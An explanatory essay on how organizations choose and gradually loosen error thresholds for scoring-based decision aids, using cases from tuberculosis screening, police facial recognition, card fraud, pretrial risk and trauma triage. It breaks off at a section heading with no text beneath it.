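# How organizations choose, and gradually loosen, acceptable error rates for AI decision aids

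## Scores, thresholds and kinds of error

A decision aid is software that scores or ranks cases and recommends an action, which a person or another process may carry out. Banks use such aids to identify loan applicants likely to default, police forces to spot wanted people in a crowd, benefit agencies to find suspicious claims, and hospitals to find patients who need attention first. The aid gives each case a numerical score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold, which lenders usually call a cut-off. No aid sorts cases perfectly, so whoever sets the threshold also determines, knowingly or not, roughly how many cases the organization will wrongly flag and how many cases it should flag but will miss.

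The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières faced that choice in 2022 while screening for tuberculosis from an X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. A program called CAD4TB scored each chest X-ray on a scale up to 100, and anyone above the threshold gave a sputum sample for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team started at 25, moved to 28 two weeks later because the aid was referring more people than the laboratory could handle, and moved to 32 the following July. By the team's count, going from 28 to 32 avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases that a threshold of 28 would catch. The manufacturer recommended 60, which would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, a result the team called unacceptable.

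Those 340 cases come only from people who scored 28 or more. Most people who scored lower gave a sample only if they had symptoms, so the true number of misses was probably higher at every setting.

### Four outcomes

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe the decision in general terms. Each case has a fact *y*, unknown at the time of the decision, which is 1 if the case is real (the borrower will default, the patient has the disease) and 0 if it is not. The aid computes a score *s(x)* from the visible features *x* alone. The usual rule is to flag the case when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. This gives four possible outcomes. A real case is a hit if flagged and a false negative, or miss, if not. A case that is not real is a false positive if flagged and a true negative if not.

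Suppose an agency scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 are real. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are real, is 2%. At one threshold, the aid flags 160 of the 200 real cases, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags) is 80%. It correctly leaves 8,820 of the other 9,800 unflagged, so its specificity (the share of the other cases that it leaves unflagged) is 90%. The remaining 980 are false positives. The aid therefore flags 1,140 cases, of which 160 are real, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are real) is 14%.

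| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 160 | 120 |
| Misses | 40 | 80 |
| False positives | 980 | 392 |
| Rightly left alone | 8,820 | 9,408 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 23% |
| Accuracy (share of all cases sorted correctly) | 89.8% | 95.3% |

People often find the 14% surprising in an aid that is right about 80% of real cases and 90% of the others. The cause is the base rate. There are 49 cases that are not real for every one that is, and a tenth of a very large group outnumbers four fifths of a small one. In general:

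positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With a base rate of 20% and nothing else changed, 67% of the flags would be right. The share falls when the event is rarer. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) tested models that predict when intensive-care patients will start on drugs to raise their blood pressure. The event was present in 0.20% of the test cases. At a threshold that caught 85% of these events, 0.43% of the flags were right, or about one in 230.

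### Why "the error rate" is ambiguous

At the lower threshold, the agency in the example could truthfully report an error rate of 10% (the share of non-real cases that were flagged), 20% (the share of real cases that were missed), 86% (the share of flags that were wrong) or 10.2% (the share of all cases that were sorted wrongly). All four figures come from the same table but use different denominators.

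The choice of denominator has long been disputed in live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is the Metropolitan Police's log of its deployments in London. On August 3, on Cricklewood Broadway, the cameras saw an estimated 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The log lists the false alert rate as 0.028%, or one in 3,500 faces, but one in six alerts, or 17%, was wrong. Most entries in the log show no false alerts. Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against the technology, complains that the police measure makes the system look far more accurate than it is. It cites a 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus with 8,600 faces, seven false alerts and one true one, where the error rate was 0.081% by the police method but 87.5% as a share of alerts. A passer-by who wants to know the chance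 of a wrongful alert needs the rate per face, while an officer about to stop somebody needs the rate per alert. Neither rate measures how often wanted people walked past unrecognized.

Overall accuracy is a worse guide than any of these when real cases are rare. In the worked example, accuracy rises from 89.8% to 95.3% while the number of misses doubles, and an aid that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. One of the models in *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of software that reads MRI scans to find high-risk pancreatic cysts, had a similar problem. On scans from one outside center, it was 85.56% accurate and had a specificity of 92.40%, but its sensitivity was 12.50%, which means it missed seven of every eight high-risk cases.

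Developers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen case that is not real. AUC is a fair measure of how well an aid ranks cases, but it summarizes all thresholds at once, so it can't show which one to use. The main intensive-care model in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* has a single AUC, but its users could run it at 70% sensitivity with 79% specificity, at 92% with 48%, or at points between. The 92% setting would miss fewer cases but give nurses many more false alarms to answer.

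### Moving the threshold and improving the model

Raising the threshold in the example removes 628 flags, of which 588 were false positives and 40 were real cases. The agency therefore avoids about 15 false positives for each extra case it misses. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision aids before use, measures this kind of change with the threshold flip rate, the share of patients whose classification changes when the threshold moves. In the example, the rate would be 6.3%. The framework includes this measure because hospitals routinely adjust thresholds after deployment, while standard evaluations report performance at one fixed setting.

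One successful increase in a threshold is weak evidence for the next, because the number of tests saved per missed case changes along the scale. In Tondo, raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved about 57 tests for each case missed. Raising it further, from 32 to the manufacturer's threshold of 60, would have saved only about 15.

Unlike a change of threshold, a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the agency bought an aid with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would have 30 misses and 490 false positives, compared with 40 and 980 at the old lower threshold. When an organization credits "improved accuracy" for a fall in false positives, it is worth checking whether misses rose over the same period. If they did, the organization may only have moved the threshold.

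Setting a threshold on a model's scores requires a number from outside the model. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) lists the usual rules: requiring a minimum sensitivity, taking the highest specificity available above that minimum, or weighing the two kinds of error by their relative harm. Many programs default to 0.5, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds well motivated under the narrow condition that both kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) rejects 0.5 for software that determines whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock from a public defibrillator, because the American Heart Association sets separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity. The researchers chose the threshold with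 the highest specificity among those that met the sensitivity requirement, and they fixed this procedure before looking at any test results.

An organization that never does such an exercise still has a threshold, usually the vendor's. In its guide to X-ray software like that used in Tondo, the Stop TB Partnership lists "set and forget" as the first of four strategies and notes that only the manufacturer can change the setting.

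### What a score means

A score may be only loosely related to the true risk and need not lie between 0 and 1, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. Of 473 people in Tondo who scored from 28 to 31 on CAD4TB and gave a sample, seven (1.5%) had tuberculosis, so a score of 28 does not mean a 28% chance of the disease. In the next band, from 32 to 35, 12 of 347 (3.5%) had it.

An aid is calibrated when its scores work as probabilities, so that about a tenth of the cases scored at 0.10 turn out to be real. (Writers on fairness also use the word for a related requirement, that among people with the same score, the rate of real cases is the same in every group.) Calibration is separate from the ability to rank. CAD4TB ranked people usefully, but its raw scores would have badly misled anyone who read them as percentages. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*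 (2024) warns that poor calibration leads doctors to systematically treat too many or too few patients.

A rule such as "act when the risk exceeds 10%" works only on calibrated scores. With other scores, someone has to test what each threshold does, and may have to repeat the tests after an update. Experts told the Tondo team that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6, so a clinic that upgraded but kept its old threshold could change its error rates.

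### Tested, actual and accepted rates

When an organization quotes an error rate, it may mean the model's rate in testing, the rate of the whole process, including staff, or the rate it has said it will accept. Published figures exist for all three in British police use of facial recognition.

Testers measure a model's error rates on cases whose answers they already know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras among ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 45, the software recognized volunteers on the watchlist in 93.8% of their passes, and the laboratory expects one false alert per 830 people with a watchlist of 18,000 faces. At 63, the software recognized them in 83.1% of passes, with fewer than one false alert per 20,000 people. These rates also depend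 on the test conditions. For example, a watchlist one tenth the size should produce about one tenth as many false alerts. The test did not include checks by human operators.

The whole process includes the operators and officers who act on alerts. The Metropolitan Police uses a different algorithm with a different score scale, so its thresholds cannot be compared with those above. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. The error count for that year is therefore ten, six or zero, depending on whether one counts alerts, conversations or arrests. These are the force's own figures, and Big Brother Watch objects that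 police have sometimes recorded an alert as true without stopping the person to verify it.

Organizations choose the error rate they accept, or at least settle into it by habit. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, suggests that in most scenarios false alerts should be no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the camera, but lets the senior officer responsible decide what is acceptable for a given use. The Metropolitan Police's reported rate was 0.0003%. That rate could grow three-hundredfold, to about 3,000 false alerts a year, and still meet the guideline, so checking against the guideline would not reveal a gradual decline in performance.

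Whether a system meets the ceiling also depends on whose error rate is measured. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert per 1,900 people overall, which is well within the guideline, but about one per 375 Black women, which is well outside it. The estimate for Black women is rough because the whole test produced only 21 false alerts at that setting.

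None of the three rates can substitute for another. Suppose reviewers in the 10,000-case example look at all 1,140 flags and correctly clear 700 of the false ones, but also clear 20 real cases by mistake. The process then has 280 false positives and 60 misses, compared with 980 and 40 for the model alone. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, argue for studying the whole decision system for this reason. In their experiment, people estimated test-takers' mathematics scores with the help of an average for similar test-takers. When that average ignored gender, participants rated women lower than men, although the women had done better. The gap disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women, an effect that inspecting the averages alone would not have revealed.

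### Loosening which error?

Loosening is a change in threshold, checking or definition after which an organization tolerates more of a named kind of error. The term is of little use unless the error is named, because most threshold changes allow more of one kind of error and less of another. When the agency raised its threshold, false positives fell from 980 to 392 and misses rose from 40 to 80. The people it no longer wrongly flags would call the new threshold stricter. But a bank is said to "loosen" its standards when it makes the same kind of change, turning away fewer applicants who would have repaid and missing more who will default.

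The two Tondo changes increased the accepted risk of missing tuberculosis. Staff saw this and at first resisted, but they accepted a higher threshold after reviewing test results broken down by score. Each change had a recorded reason and supporting data, so neither was drift, which is loosening that builds up without a recorded decision based on evidence.

A rise in missed faces can more easily go unnoticed than a rise in false alerts. *Key performance metrics* gives a figure for acceptable false alerts but none for misses, which a force can measure only by sending known people past its own cameras. If a force raised the Corsight threshold from 45 to 63, its false alerts would fall from one in 830 to fewer than one in 20,000 and its published record would improve, but the share of watchlisted people it failed to recognize would rise from about 6% to 17%.

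## Deriving a threshold from the cost of each error

An organization can calculate its threshold if it can put a cost on each kind of error and its aid gives calibrated scores. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) spells out its steps.

### From two costs to a threshold

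Take a case that has probability *p* of being real, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a miss. If the organization flags the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the case alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

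(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the organization should flag the case when

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. An organization therefore doesn't have to put a monetary value on either error, as long as it can say how many errors of one kind it would accept to avoid one of the other.

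In practice, correct decisions have costs and benefits too. In Elkan's general version, C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a false case compared with leaving it alone, and C_FN is the extra cost of leaving a real case alone compared with flagging it. The cost of a miss is therefore only the part of the harm that flagging would have prevented. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Doctors should prescribe it to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though heart attacks would be just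 as serious.

Cost tables are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticizes a published table for a set of German loan applications that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower (the lost profit), 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to both correct decisions. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether the applicant was good or bad, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. This error makes the bank's total costs wrong but happens not to change the threshold, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way. A bank that counted the profit twice, as a cost of refusing a good borrower and as a gain from lending to one, would raise its threshold to two in seven.

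For aids whose scores are not calibrated, Ling and Sheng describe trying different thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

### A card-payment example

Suppose a bank estimates that wrongly declining a legitimate card payment costs it 5 and that letting a fraudulent one through costs it 95. Its threshold for declining a payment is then a fraud probability of 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5%. If the bank reviews what happens to customers after a wrongful decline and raises the cost of that error to 15, the threshold becomes 15 ÷ (15 + 95), or 13.6%.

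| | Wrongful decline costs 5 | Wrongful decline costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 13.6% |
| Expected cost of declining a payment with a 10% chance of fraud | 4.50 | 13.50 |
| Expected cost of approving it | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Cheaper choice | Decline | Approve |

The bank now approves payments with a fraud probability between 5% and 13.6%, which it used to decline. It accepts more missed fraud than before, but the model hasn't changed, so a report on the model's AUC or calibration would show no difference. Whether the looser threshold is justified depends entirely on the evidence for the figure of 15.

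A rise in fraud, by contrast, should not change the threshold. The formula omits the base rate because a calibrated probability already reflects it, so when fraud becomes more common, the probabilities should rise instead. Elkan gives a correction for a model calibrated at the old base rate. If the share of fraudulent payments doubles from 1% to 2%, a payment that the model scores at 3% has a 5.9% chance of being fraudulent, and a bank with a 5% threshold should decline it. The correction assumes that fraud has become more frequent but looks the same as before.

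A single threshold is also a simplification, because a large fraud costs more than a small one. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the full amount of any fraud it approves, and earns 2% on legitimate payments it approves. The threshold for refusing a payment is then a fraud probability of about 40% for $10, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

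### Reading a threshold backwards

The same algebra turns any threshold *t* into a ratio of costs:

C_FP ÷ C_FN = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 0.9 implies that a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, a threshold of 0.5 that the two are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.05 that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, as in the first version of the card example. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a threshold of 0.1 as being comfortable with nine false positives for each true positive. That ratio applies to cases right at the threshold. Most flagged cases score higher, so the flags as a whole should contain fewer than nine false positives for each true positive.

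Few organizations seem to have derived their thresholds this way. American cancer guidelines recommend annual surveillance for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is below 1.7%, and some form of preventive treatment for women above it. Under the cost rule, a 1.7% threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who would not. Dominitz and Manski, in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, searched the guidelines' documentation for a rationale for the figure and found none. They add that doctors and researchers have seldom used the cost rule to choose thresholds, although medical researchers had derived it by 1975.

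Researchers who judge models by accuracy also adopt a cost ratio, usually without mentioning it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that maximizing accuracy is equivalent to minimizing total cost when both kinds of error cost the same. In criminal sentencing, maximizing accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while researchers at the third, on health, favored AUC.

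This supports the view that a threshold is a value judgement. A model can estimate how likely a case is to be real, but somebody still has to weigh the two harms against each other, and no record of past cases contains that weighting. This is true even in the card example, where the bank could measure both costs in money, because counting only its own money is a judgement about whose losses matter. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about discrimination law, arguing that an algorithm without a fairness adjustment is no more value-neutral than one with an adjustment.

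A threshold implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors even when nobody chose that ratio. A hospital that runs software at a default of 0.5 may never have compared the two errors, but its patients get the same decisions as if it had compared them and judged them equally bad.

### Capping one kind of error

An organization that can't agree on costs may find it easier to agree on a limit. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which takes its name from two statisticians who developed it for hypothesis tests around 1930, fixes the highest tolerable rate of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible:

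minimize the miss rate, subject to false positive rate ≤ α

Here the false positive rate is the share of non-real cases that the aid flags, and α is the chosen limit. For a given score, the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit. The defibrillator researchers in the previous section used the same method in reverse, starting from a minimum sensitivity.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) warn in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* that if an organization sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of past non-real cases exceed it, the true rate may still be much higher than 5%, because the past cases are only a sample. Their method sets aside non-real cases not used in training, sorts them by score, and picks a threshold high enough that the true rate will probably stay within the limit. When data are scarce, this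 higher threshold can make the aid miss many more real cases. With a limit of 5% and a required confidence of 95%, an organization needs at least 59 set-aside cases, and with exactly 59 it must set the threshold at the highest score among them.

Limiting one error rate this way does not limit the other. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, tested the approach on the records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, using a model built partly on COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending. When they limited the share of non-reoffenders labeled as reoffenders to 25%, the model missed well over 25% of reoffenders. They then let the model leave people unclassified when it was uncertain. This kept both error rates to 25% among the people it classified, but left 64% of people unclassified on average. With limits of 20%, it left 96% unclassified.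 No threshold on the model's score could have met both limits while classifying everyone.

Tian and Feng (2021) note in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that limiting an error rate does not require anybody to specify costs. But they solve the problem by converting it into one with costs, which shows that a limit implies a judgment about how bad one error is relative to the other. A 4% limit on false positives would force the agency with 10,000 cases from the previous section to use the higher threshold, which avoids about 15 false positives for each extra miss. That makes sense only if a miss is less than about 15 times as bad as a false positive. If the base rate rose, the same limit would imply a different ratio, even though nobody had reconsidered the ratio.

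The limit itself may have little justification. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes the usual 5% limit in hypothesis testing as a longstanding convention.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start instead from the fact that reasonable people disagree about the costs. They take the threshold as a statement of somebody's preferences and ask which model would serve that person best. The measure they use is net benefit, which counts hits and subtracts false positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

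net benefit = (hits ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of cases. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases in every hundred people with no false positives at all.

The agency's two settings illustrate the exchange rate. For somebody whose threshold is 5%, 19 false positives cancel out one hit. The lower setting, with 160 hits and 980 false positives, is then worth 108 hits, and the higher setting, with 120 and 392, is worth 99. For somebody whose threshold is 10%, nine false positives cancel out one hit, and the order reverses: the lower setting is worth 51 hits and the higher one 76. For both people, flagging nobody is worth zero, and flagging all 10,000 cases would be worth less than zero.

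A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each model, for flagging everybody, and for flagging nobody. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a high-grade tumor. Doctors commonly offer all such men a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, using a prediction model to choose whom to biopsy would be as good as avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. A doctor whose threshold is below 2% or 3% would do better to biopsy everybody. The plot stops at a threshold of 20% because the researchers think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

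If one model has the highest curve across the whole range of plausible thresholds, a hospital can choose it without first agreeing on how serious each kind of error is, though it still needs a threshold before using the model on a patient. If the curves cross within that range, the choice of model also depends on how serious each kind of error is. For that case, Flores and colleagues propose averaging each model's performance over only the plausible thresholds.

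### A pretrial risk flag

A reanalysis of an American court's decision aid shows how much can depend on the cost ratio. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) used data from a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the results of the Public Safety Assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases. The assessment gives arrested people points for a current violent charge, other pending charges and earlier convictions. It flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a new violent offense before trial, and the flag automatically triggers a recommendation of cash bail.

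The researchers set the cost of a flag at 1, representing the expense of detention and the damage to defendants and their communities, and then varied the cost of a violent offense. When the offense cost between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, their method recommended raising the threshold from 4 points to 6, which would cut the number of flags by 95%. At 11 times or more, it recommended keeping the threshold at 4. Two officials who agreed on the data, but set the cost of a violent offense at 10 and 12 times that of a flag, would disagree about nearly all of the people now flagged.

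These figures come from a more cautious method than the simple cost rule. The assessment flags everyone with four or more points, so the researchers could not observe what a judge would do with an assessment that had five points and no flag. They had to assume that the effects of flagging and of not flagging change only gradually from one point total to the next. They then chose the threshold that did best under the worst effects consistent with the data. When violent offenses are very costly, this caution favors the existing rule. The result at 11 and above is therefore weak evidence that 4 is the right threshold; it mostly reflects how little the experiment revealed about the alternatives. The recommended change is also a single, hypothetical one, which would accept more missed violent offenses in exchange for far fewer false positives.

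### Where the costs come from

The rule assumes that someone knows the costs. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, put the average malpractice payment for a failure to diagnose breast cancer at close to $1 million per litigated case, and the cost of follow-up after a false positive at about $1,200. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of 0.12%. But a missed cancer does not always lead to a lawsuit. If one in a hundred did, the expected payment would be $10,000 per miss and the threshold would be 10.7%, about 90 times higher. Neither calculation includes the harm to the patient. An organization can calculate the threshold for a range of plausible costs. If the thresholds vary as widely as they do here, it should study the costs before it adjusts the model.

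A second premise is that the two harms can be measured on the same scale. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, express the cost of detaining a defendant in units of violent crime prevented, and conclude that a court should detain people whose risk exceeds that cost. Many people would deny that time in jail and an assault have any common unit. The usual reply is that a court already makes this trade when it detains some defendants and releases others. The reply is sound, but it shows only that an observer can calculate a ratio from the court's behavior, not that any one ratio is correct. A judge might find anything from 5 to 50 defensible.

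The rule also assumes that whoever sets the threshold bears all the costs. In the card example, the bank pays for missed fraud, but the customer whose card fails at the checkout bears much of the cost of a wrongful decline. The original 5 might cover only the bank's lost fees and calls to its help line, while the other 10 represents the customer's time and embarrassment. In that case the bank raised its threshold because it had started to count other people's losses, which the rule does not require it to do. The problem is sharper for courts, since false positives harm defendants and misses harm the public.

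Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a fair prediction-based procedure sets its threshold to give appropriate weight to the interests of everyone it exposes to the risk of a wrong decision. On this view, a bank or court that ignores other people's costs should include them in C_FP and C_FN at full weight. That seems right as a minimum, but the formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A threshold could have the lowest total cost even if the same neighborhood suffered most of the false positives year after year.

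Finally, a single threshold assumes that average costs suit everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all violent crimes as equally costly, and detention as equally costly for every defendant, because individual costs are hard to estimate. Dominitz and Manski tested the effect of such averaging by simulating four groups for whom treatment had very different value. They measured the largest loss of welfare each policy could cause compared with the ideal decision. With perfectly accurate probabilities and the best single threshold, the largest loss was 0.28. It was 0.20 when treatments were chosen without any data on risk, and zero with accurate probabilities and a separate threshold for each group. The groups differed more than many real ones would, but the example shows that good predictions can do worse than none when everybody gets the same threshold. Doctors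 already vary some thresholds. For example, bowel-cancer screening recommendations in effect set a higher risk threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for younger people, because complications are more likely and the benefits arrive later.

### Rights and rare, very large losses

Some critics would reject the calculation even if the costs were known exactly. They hold that people have a right not to be jailed for what they might do, and that no amount of prevented crime justifies violating it. If they are right, courts should not use the cost rule to decide whom to detain. A weaker version of the objection would still leave room for the rule. The law could forbid detention below some high probability, and a court could apply the cost rule only above that floor. Because the floor would rest on an argument about rights, officials could not lower it by revising an estimate of what detention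 costs. A cap on the false positive rate gives less protection, because it limits how often the procedure wrongs innocent people as a group but still allows it to detain a particular person on weak evidence.

The other difficulty is that expected cost is an average, so two thresholds can have the same expected cost even though one produces many small losses and the other an occasional ruinous one. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore choose thresholds by conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. In their case study of AI-assisted mammography, the threshold that maximized accuracy had a conditional value-at-risk 77% higher than the best available in routine screening, and 297% higher in diagnostic use. The gap is so large partly because accuracy ignores the difference in cost between errors, so a hospital already using the cost rule should expect a smaller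 gap.

An organization that fears ruin can still use the cost rule by assigning a higher cost to the errors that might ruin it. This works when a single miss can be catastrophic, but it works less well when losses arrive together, as when one flawed model misses the same kind of tumor in many hospitals at once, because the formula is applied to one case at a time. The losses in the mammography study are those of the company that supplies the software, so the safest threshold for the company may not be the safest for patients.

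## What makes an error rate acceptable

Organizations often call an error rate acceptable because staff did no better before they had the tool, because a professional body recommends it, because reducing it further would cost too much, or because it was the software's default. They seldom calculate a threshold from costs.

In *Acceptable Risk*, a book about how societies decide which hazards to live with, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1981) argue that people strictly speaking accept options rather than risks. They accept an option, with all its costs and benefits, because they prefer it to the alternatives they considered. A test that misses 10% of cases may be a good choice for a clinic that would otherwise screen nobody, but a bad one for a clinic that could buy a test missing 3% at the same price. The same error rate can therefore stop being acceptable once a better option appears.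 With a bigger laboratory, the tuberculosis team in Tondo might have had no reason to raise its first threshold.

### The usual grounds

Cost-benefit analysis fits this argument best because it compares options directly. However, the costs are hard to agree on, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Comparing an aid with human practice is probably the most intuitive way to justify an error rate. If the aid makes no more errors than the people now doing the job, replacing or assisting them seems to make nobody worse off. That holds only if the aid and the people face the same cases and evaluators count each kind of error separately. Existing practice may also be poor. Fischhoff and colleagues use "bootstrapping" for methods that treat the risks people have lived with as a guide to the risks they should accept, and object that such methods carry old mistakes forward.

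A professional or legal standard saves each organization from repeating the analysis, but only if someone did the analysis before setting the standard. The 1.7% threshold for breast-cancer prevention in the previous section, for example, had no documented rationale. Complying may also protect an organization in court, which is a good reason to comply but little evidence that the rate is right.

Under British safety law, whether a risk is acceptable depends instead on how much money and effort it would take to reduce it further. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may decline a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator,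 added numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the organization has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

These limits apply to a person's risk of death, so an organization has to convert its error rate into that risk before using them. Suppose one resident in 1,000 suffers a serious injury each year, an aid misses 5% of serious injuries, and a miss adds two percentage points to the patient's chance of dying. The average resident's yearly risk of death from a miss is then 1 in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. For someone who has just been seriously injured, the risk of death from a miss is 1 in 1,000.

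The vendor's default is the weakest reason for accepting an error rate. A vendor may have tested its product more thoroughly than any customer could, but it does not know the customer's alternatives. The Tondo team, for example, found the manufacturer's default unacceptable. A default is a sensible place to start testing, but an organization that keeps it without testing lets the vendor decide how to balance false positives against false negatives.

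### The trauma targets

Trauma care is a good test of these grounds because its targets are explicit. American ambulance crews use a national list of criteria, such as low blood pressure or a suspected skull fracture, to decide whether to take an injured person to an ordinary hospital or to a trauma center, which is equipped for severe injuries. The list works much like a decision aid on paper. Sending a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital is called undertriage (a miss), and sending a lightly injured patient to a trauma center is called overtriage (a false positive).

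The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014), a manual for trauma centers, sets a goal of less than 5% undertriage and puts acceptable overtriage at 25% to 35%. These limits rest on a rough comparison of the harm each error does. Overtriage sends a patient to a trauma center unnecessarily, which does the patient little medical harm but uses up staff and money, while undertriage delays specialist care, which can kill. In a disaster, the College wants overtriage kept to a minimum because a rush of lightly injured patients can endanger the others.

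The figures seem to have come from professional agreement. According to *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017), the 2006 edition described overtriage of 25% to 50% as generally agreed to be acceptable for keeping undertriage below 5%. The 2014 edition lowered the upper limit to 35%, explaining that "most agree". Davis and colleagues knew of no study validating either range. *Triage of the Trauma Patient* (Barraco, Chiu and colleagues, 2010), a guideline from an association of trauma surgeons, instead describes the College's scheme as resting on 5% to 10% undertriage and 30% to 50% overtriage.

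The 2014 revision was a single documented change, and it tightened the limit on false positives (overtriage), so it was not drift. But nobody seems to have shown that a trauma system could reduce overtriage to 35% without missing more serious injuries.

The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires centers to review their overtriage and undertriage rates, but the entry gives no figure for either. (A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect in October 2027.) The older numbers remain in use elsewhere. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*, the 2021 revision of the ambulance criteria by Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, cites targets of at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage.

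Even the 35% limit on overtriage has two meanings. The College measures overtriage as the lightly injured share of all patients sent to a trauma center. Newgard and colleagues describe it as the share of patients with minor to moderate injuries who are sent there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people have serious injuries and crews take 95 of them to a trauma center. A 35% limit then allows about 51 unnecessary trips by the College's definition and 315 by the other.

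### How the definition changes the rate

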